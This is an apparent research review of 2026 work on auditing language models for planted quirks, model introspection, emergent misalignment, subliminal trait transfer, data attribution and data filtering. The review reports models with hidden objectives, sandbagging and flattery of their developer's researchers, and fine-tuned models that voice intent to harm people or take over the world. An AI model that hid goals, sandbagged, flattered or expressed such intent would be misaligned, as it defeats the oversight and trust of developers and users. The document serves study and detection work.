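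Success still varied widely with how the model had acquired its quirk. An automated investigator using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. It succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, and 16.3 per cent of the time when a fresh model had picked up the quirk by imitating a quirky one. Working the quirk into the original data is the closest of these methods to how an unwanted habit would really arise, so most benchmarks are probably too easy. The best results also generally required a copy of the model without the quirk for comparison, which the developer of a new frontier model often doesn't have.

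Planting a cause can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the extra training often damages a model's general abilities. One publicly released model, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Across 19 models from the submarine and cake-baking collection, the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on an undamaged one, though the sample is small and the models differed in training method as well as damage.

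This weakens an otherwise attractive argument in *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which models use a planted rule to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. *Pando* argues that such a rule is simpler than anything a model would learn by itself, so a method that can't recover it is unlikely to work in a real audit. But the model that gave no reasons came from this benchmark. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the benchmark's models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most, so failure on the original models was partly a result of how they were trained.

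A planted behaviour may sometimes be barely present in the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. The success rates above come from the larger Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more than the original model did, but the screening suggests that some failures to find a behaviour may be due to its weakness rather than to the investigator.

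When a search finds nothing, that is evidence only against behaviours the search could have detected. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find this behaviour, so a clean result from any of them would have been almost no evidence that the model lacked it, however thorough the search. Making the model write the user's messages, using varied prompts from another model, exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

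### Reporting an injected concept

Researchers can also plant causes to test a model's knowledge of itself. In the "lightning" experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the claim of detection into the model's reply, whereas Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, let the model decide whether to make the claim. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction representing dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added this direction to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected one. To pass, the model had to say yes before it mentioned the word, and then identify the concept. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

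Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercially released models claimed to detect one. In one failure, the model denied noticing anything and added a remark about the ocean, which was the injected concept. When a model succeeds, Lindsey treats only the detection and the concept's name as verified, and allows that the model may have made up its descriptions of how the thought felt.

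Lindsey tested whether injections make a model more inclined to say yes by repeating them with unrelated questions whose answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections pushed small open models towards yes on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. A model can also detect an injection without being able to name the concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, reported 61 per cent of injected concepts but named only 3.3 per cent.

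*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability to detect injections to the later stages of training. After pretraining alone, Google's Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished model made no false reports but detected only 10.8 per cent of injections at a moderate strength. Removing the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. A model that denies noticing an injection may therefore have the information but have learned not to report it.

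In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) investigated what the models detect by adding trials in which the activations were unchanged but the prompt described the model as obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injections in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, both models failed to distinguish altered text from altered activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything irregular, without specifically monitoring their own activations. They could not test Opus 4.1 itself.

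This distinction matters for oversight because a preference acquired in training is present in every conversation, so it is not irregular to the model. A model could detect every injected concept and still have no way to detect that it favours one supplier.

### Predicting and describing its own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (2024) also tested self-knowledge, but without access to activations. Researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same data. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggested that it had information about itself that the second could not learn from the first model's behaviour.

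Later results seem to conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. These findings could both hold if the same knowledge and biases affect a model's explanation and its later answers, because the explanation would then help predict those answers even if the model had not inspected its own workings. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared the self-descriptions of twelve models with predictions made from outside, and found no sign that more capable models describe themselves better across different situations.

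Training models to report their own behaviour may help. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own. On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time. They reported 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58 per cent for theirs, which would reduce the lead to one point. Applied to AISI's two sandbaggers, the add-on produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for models that weren't sandbagging. The difference is real evidence of sandbagging, which the blue team had struggled to detect, but the signal is noisy.

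Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on with a replica of the hidden-objective model from Marks and colleagues' game. The replica reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from 2 without the add-on. It never reported the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

In a further experiment, they planted two behaviours before training the add-on instead of afterwards. The model then described them in 8 and 10 per cent of responses, down from 22 and 26 per cent. A habit produced by a developer's own training would also be present before the add-on was trained.

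## Training experiments in which models learned more than their data showed

In the auditing experiments, researchers deliberately trained the habits into the models. A model can also learn a habit that its developers never chose and that appears in none of its training examples. The reason is easiest to see with a training set small enough to read in full.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

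Suppose a developer wants a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trains it on three pairs from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Does the second follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Yes |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | No |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | No |

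One rule that fits all three pairs is to answer yes when the truth of the first sentence guarantees the truth of the second. Another is to answer yes when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Every word of "She turned to him" appears in the first sentence of its pair, but "never" and "house" are missing from the first sentences of the other two pairs. If the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor", the first rule gives no and the second gives yes, because both sentences use the same words.

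The developer could add that pair to the data with the answer "no". This would eliminate the word rule, but not a stricter version that also requires the people to appear in the same order in both sentences. The stricter rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The student was stopped by the doctor" and the second is "The student stopped the doctor". The data underdetermine the rule because each new example eliminates some rules and leaves others.

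Training still produces only one rule. The architecture makes some rules easier to represent than others, and the optimisation algorithm, or optimiser, reaches some sooner. When several rules are about equally easy to reach, the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of any new parameters and the order of the examples, can determine which one the model learns.

### The same training, repeated a hundred times

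McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much the random seed matters. They fine-tuned the same pretrained copy of BERT, an early Google language model, on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of a small classifier added on top.

On MNLI's standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs like the doctor and lawyer example, where the word rule fails. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent and averaged 19 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so a model near zero was consistently applying a wrong rule, and even the best model had not fully learned the right one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who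 found that the better and worse models lie in separate basins of the training loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

On passive sentences such as the one about the student, no model scored above 4 per cent. All 100 models learned much the same wrong rule for these sentences, so the error came from the data, the architecture and the pretrained model rather than the random seed.

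D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in systems for medical imaging, health records and other uses. They call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. For example, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated photographs.

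They also repeated BERT's pretraining with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at it, but they differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy on the similarity task predicted this correlation poorly, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the correlation.

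D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from one in which the data favor the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous. Every model trained on those images should learn to use the ink, and better images would help. When the data fail to distinguish between rules, repeated training runs produce models that behave differently, so a developer can detect the problem by training several times. This takes little compute for BERT but is hardly practical for a model trained on 33 trillion tokens.

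### From insecure code to threats of violence

BERT's errors stayed within the task it was trained on, but *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, with a journal version in 2026) reported a much wider effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. Its answers to questions about unrelated subjects then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, since a model is "misaligned" when its behaviour goes against what its developers and users want. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect.

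How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the responses were interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also ran a more informative control than the secure code. They kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. When a user asks for ordinary code and gets code with a security hole, the example supports both "write insecure code" and "act against the user", but if the user asked for the hole, it supports only the first rule.

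Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning of this kind teaches a general disposition, which they call a character. They fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version of the training data used answers from a model instructed to be evil, and the other used answers that were merely incorrect. The evil answers produced much stronger misalignment on other questions and left scores on the MMLU exam questions almost unchanged, while the incorrect answers produced almost no misalignment but lowered the scores.

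This is good evidence that broad misalignment need not come from damaged knowledge. But the evil answers display the trait openly, so a reader would expect some of it to spread. The scoring also makes the contrast easier to find, because Su and colleagues count a response as misaligned only if it shows clear intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or plainly unethical acts. A model that had become reckless but not malicious would score close to zero.

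A persona can also shift when the data contain nothing harmful. In work from December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the models sometimes adopted the persona of someone from the period the names came from. The examples fit both the narrow rule "use old names for birds" and the broad rule "write as people did then". A person checking the data would probably have noticed the old names, but might not have expected the change to reach beyond birds.

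### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained comparison models on secure code and repeated everything with a second seed. Each model completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with ending the friendship after training on secure code, and with tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. They scored more than a million responses across this and their other tests.

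They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds, and three more showed it with one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second was statistically significant. Larger models tended to have larger gaps ($r = 0.67$ across 13 models), although the few models with 200 billion parameters or more account for most of that correlation.

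They call the effect overtraining mainly because of when it appears. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs that eventually showed the effect, these copies had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task on average. The misalignment therefore appeared after the models had learned most of the task, which can still be early in training. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last such copy came at step 8 of 40.

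OpenAI does not release intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to 3 per cent of the default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the task.

These results count strongly against the idea that any narrow fine-tuning on bad examples will corrupt any model. A developer who watches for misalignment can often stop in time. But the remedy has limits that the paper's title obscures:

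- A copy with no statistically significant misalignment may still have some. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.
- Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned by the end. The misalignment appeared early, and no model could learn 90 per cent of the task without it. Some of this is unsurprising, because the test included questions about safety and harm.
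- To choose a stopping point, the developer has to test for the unwanted behaviour, which requires suspecting it.

Overtraining also explains when the misalignment appears without explaining why more practice at insecure code should affect what a model writes about betrayal.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on a narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate schedule. Misalignment generally increased as training loss decreased. No schedule produced a meaningfully less misaligned model that fitted the data equally well.

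This can be consistent with the finding that a model can learn the task before it becomes misaligned, because the two studies measure learning differently. A model may already write insecure code whenever asked while its loss continues to fall, because it is still assigning more probability to the exact wording of the training examples. Early stopping gives up that further decrease in loss, which the developer may not need. The studies also used different data, and a search over learning-rate schedules for one model and one dataset cannot rule out a better solution in other settings.

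Zhang and colleagues cite evidence from Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the generally misaligned solution more easily than the narrow one. If so, the data fit both solutions, and the training process favours the broad one. Repeated runs would then tend to produce similar results, unlike McCoy's, but this would not show that the data had specified the broad solution.

### A preference carried by numbers

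In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues tested whether a trait could spread through training examples that, unlike those in the experiments above, did not resemble it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They then filtered its output and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

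In their replication, Nief and colleagues gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction, to love a particular animal. They discarded any output containing anything but three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They then trained the student on these examples without the instruction and asked it 50 questions, 100 times each.

Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model. A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why this might matter. Suppose that both start from parameters $\theta_0$ and that some earlier training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs change with the parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step of size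 $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step has no component pointing away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also move the student toward the teacher's preference for cats. If the student starts from different parameters, its matrix differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

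The argument covers only small training steps and shows only that the student's parameters move toward the teacher's, so the trait may not become visible. It also doesn't directly apply to a teacher whose trait comes from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation for that case. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the idea, the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction.

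According to the same summary, many of these experiments do not show whether the student model acquired a preference or only a tendency to mention a concept. For example, if a teacher model prefers owls and its student often mentions owls, asking the student for its favourite animal does not distinguish between the two.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original matrix of parameters $W_0$ alone and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, to produce

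$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ scales it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before training, 8.9 per cent of responses to the animal questions contained "wolf". After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the parameters directly, the effect disappeared.

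It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, produced "wolf" in 97.9 per cent of responses under the same prompt. Under Qwen's default prompt the figure was 0.9 per cent. Such a model would look normal or almost entirely changed depending on one line of text, so a test under the wrong prompt would miss the effect. (These counts include some wolverines, because the researchers searched for the string "wolf".)

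In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show that the LoRA explanation is incomplete, because they also found transfer in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, when they trained all its parameters with a plain optimiser. They also tested whether transfer requires a shared starting model, using versions of Pythia that differ only in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both.

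For each pairing, they counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had been trained on numbers generated by an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
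| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the count in the last row is far above chance, so teacher and student do not strictly need a shared starting point. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that they do. A shared starting point still matters in practice, because the typical effect between unrelated models was tiny. A developer who fine-tunes on another company's reasoning traces therefore faces less risk from this mechanism than one who trains on the output of a model with the same starting point. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that preferences can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, and such text can carry meaning that numbers cannot.

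Tang and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the numbers carried part of the signal. They counted how often a biased teacher produced each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these sequences retained 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer, even though their order was random. In OLMo-1B, a model from another family, they retained 5 to 36 per cent. Earlier studies of chat models had found that related changes, such as shuffling the numbers, mostly destroyed the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models. Where frequencies do carry the signal, a statistician who compared the numbers with those of the unbiased model could detect that something was unusual, but would not know that it meant "wolf".

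### What reading the data leaves out

The number experiments are the clearest evidence that inspecting the training data is not enough to know what a model will learn. The same sequences can give one student model a strong preference and another almost none. An inspector would also need to know about the student and, in Nief's experiments, the LoRA rank and the system prompt.

Ordinary data can have unexpected effects too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, which a reviewer would not have learned from reading the answers. The models may simply have lost part of their earlier safety training, which harmless fine-tuning can also erode.

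The result of training isn't random, since a run with the same seed, data and software can in principle be repeated exactly. Some results also hardly depend on the seed. All of McCoy's models failed on passives, and nearly all of Tang's student models acquired some of the preference when the teacher was a copy of the same model. Emergent misalignment varied systematically with model size and how closely the model had fitted the data. Some of the outcome may be detectable beforehand, since Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would score on individual questions afterwards.

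## How well the effects of training data can be predicted, traced and steered

Besides Zhang and colleagues, two other groups tried in 2026 to predict the effects of fine-tuning from the activations of the original model.

### Forecasting where misalignment will appear

After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, a model gives harmful answers to some unrelated questions and not to others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which ones, using only the model as it was before fine-tuning. They recorded its activations at the last token of the training prompts and averaged them to get a central point $\mu$. For a new question with activations $h$, they then computed the distance

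$$d = 1 - \frac{h \cdot \mu}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

The distance is small when the model represents the question much as it represents the training prompts.

The researchers fine-tuned six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested them on 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. A model told to be evil had given a harmful answer to every one of these questions. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness score of its answer averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. The same distances hardly correlated with the original models' scores (−0.07), so the method was not simply picking out questions that models always answer badly.

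The figure overstates how well the method predicts individual answers. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which hides differences within each group. They also reported the best layer for each combination, although many other layers gave clear correlations too. For the three advice datasets, the nearest questions tended to be the most open-ended ones, which leave a model more room to give a harmful answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where there was no such pattern.

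Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the data rather than the adoption of an evil character. Their evidence is a comparison between fine-tuned models and models prompted to be evil. Distance predicted harmfulness in the fine-tuned models (an average correlation of −0.75) but not, on average, in the prompted ones (−0.08). However, the average for the prompted models combines very different results. The correlation was +0.69 for Google's Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, which is as strong as Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning. The comparison is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model equally evil everywhere, but a character that some questions bring out more than others could produce the same pattern.

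When the same researchers fine-tuned an Olmo model on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the direction in its activations associated with misalignment reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the corresponding direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. A correction that works after one fine-tuning run can therefore increase misalignment after another. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by turning medical advice into a function that returns the same advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

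### Forecasting how one value affects another

Training data meant to improve a model can also have side effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which training models to be warmer led them to flatter users and make more errors. To map such effects, they took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time. They then gave each model scenarios in which two values conflict and scored how strongly it favored each.

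Suppose a model sides with honesty in 60 per cent of the relevant scenarios, and in 70 per cent after training on fairness. The training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap, so the effect of fairness on honesty is 0.25. In general, if the share moves from $a$ to $a'$, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} (a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if } a' \ge a, \\ (a'-a)/a & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods used activations and reached 0.45. One of them represents a value by the difference between a model's activations on responses that follow the value and those on responses that violate it.

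A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. No measure of similarity could account for all of it, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty. But this asymmetry only lowers the highest possible correlation to 0.89, so most of the shortfall has some other cause. The result for written descriptions matters for drafting a constitution, since two values that sound related may have little effect on each other in training.

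The activation-based measure also helped predict how well a model would keep to a combination of values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on six values. They then inserted a response that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model went along with it. Models whose six values had similar activations tended to resist more often (a correlation of 0.43).

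### Influence functions

Attribution works in the opposite direction. It starts with a model's answer and looks for the training examples responsible. The obvious way to test an example is to retrain the model without it, but that requires a separate training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training example $z$, a query $z'$, a loss $L$ and final parameters $\theta^*$, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score as

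$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*).$$

The last factor is the gradient at the training example, which measures how the loss on $z$ would change with each parameter, and so how strongly $z$ was affecting that parameter at the end of training. $H$ is the curvature, a matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives the direction and relative size of the shift in the parameters if $z$ were removed. They would move further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply. The gradient at the query converts that shift into a change in the loss on $z'$, and dividing the resulting score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change. A positive score means that removing $z$ would make the model worse at the query.

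For example, let a model have a single parameter $\theta$ and a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ on a number $x$, and let its training data be ten numbers that average 5, one of which is 14. Training sets $\theta$ to 5. The curvature is 1 and the gradient at the 14 is $5 - 14 = -9$, so the formula predicts that removing the 14 will shift $\theta$ by $-9/10$, to 4.1. The actual new value is 4, the average of the other nine numbers. If the query is 3, its gradient is 2, and the formula predicts that its loss will fall by $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. It actually falls by 1.5, so the estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size.

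Large networks often don't meet the assumptions behind this calculation. The formula requires training to have ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss of a large network often has directions that are flat or curve downwards, in which case $H$ may have no inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that, with the standard fixes, the score no longer estimates the effect of removing the example. $H$ is also far too big to compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters it would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it, for instance with products of much smaller matrices for each layer. Even the true effect of removing one example depends heavily on the randomness of retraining.

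### Datamodels

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid the assumptions about curvature by actually retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets $S$ of the data and record each model's output for one fixed query. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were included:

$$g(S) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[z_i \in S].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[z_i \in S]$ is 1 if example $i$ was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't, so $w_i$ is the estimated effect of including that example.

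A linear formula predicts poorly when several documents repeat the same fact, and pretraining text repeats most well-known facts many times. Suppose that three documents give the length of an obscure river, and a model answers correctly (an output of 1) if it has seen at least one of them. If each document is in a random half of the subsets, the best linear fit has a constant of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 for each document. It predicts 0.5 for a model that has seen none of them and 1.25 for one that has seen all three, where the true values are 0 and 1. Removing one document at a time also fails, because the other two still supply the answer, so each document appears to have no influence.

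The same additive assumption underlies a common test of other attribution methods, the linear datamodelling score. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, researchers add up a method's scores for the examples in each subset of the training data and check whether the totals rank the subsets in the same order as the outputs of models retrained on them. Researchers keep these tests small because they require so much retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applied the test to a small image classifier and a language model with 14 million parameters, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) used GPT-2, a model from 2019.

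### How accurate is attribution?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a grammatical construction or a fact, removed the sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. They then took queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked whether the ten sentences ranked highest by influence functions came from the removed set.

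For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten did. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30 per cent, while a keyword search scored 100 per cent. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. When the model was trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names.

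These may not all be mistakes, because the filtering results suggest that sentences about Paris alone can support the answer. Of the facts that appeared often enough to test, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 right. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not too common. The new model got only 261 of those 660 facts wrong. It may have got some of the others right because the filter missed sentences, but a model can also infer a fact from related ones or be right because one answer is common. The low scores therefore partly reflect how hard it is to say which sentences a model learned a fact from.

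Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removed this ambiguity by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts that it could have learned only from their documents, such as a new function that always returns the same value. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when only one stated each fact, but fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when 50 did. The best of the other gradient-based methods fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Keyword search again did well, helped by the functions' unusual names.

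Part of the problem was in the gradient. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - p$. At a probability of 0.99 this factor is only 0.01, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by replacing the loss $-\log p$ with $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading ones, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found by the simplest method from 1 to 100 per cent. The new loss also helped on a benchmark of real facts, so at least some of the poor performance is a fixable engineering problem.

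Evidence from larger models is less encouraging. In models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, Ruis and colleagues found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting examples. However, the benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts, such as one that replaced Italy with Canada, and found that removing the ten top-ranked examples for each name and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often. Attribution methods did better at this than simpler baselines. These findings are compatible if attribution works best when a few unusual examples are responsible for an answer. It would then be more useful for investigating suspected data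 tampering than for explaining why a model prefers one supplier.

### Removing knowledge

Developers can also choose training data to produce a particular result. The strongest evidence that this works comes from removing data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

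The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when the researchers scored each possible answer separately instead of showing the models a list of options. Their general knowledge was not measurably worse. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the removed knowledge, though it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to a finished model. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with such safeguards. But they could still reason with the removed facts when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

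Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more this filtering worsened its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between these predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, predictions worsened mostly for those families.

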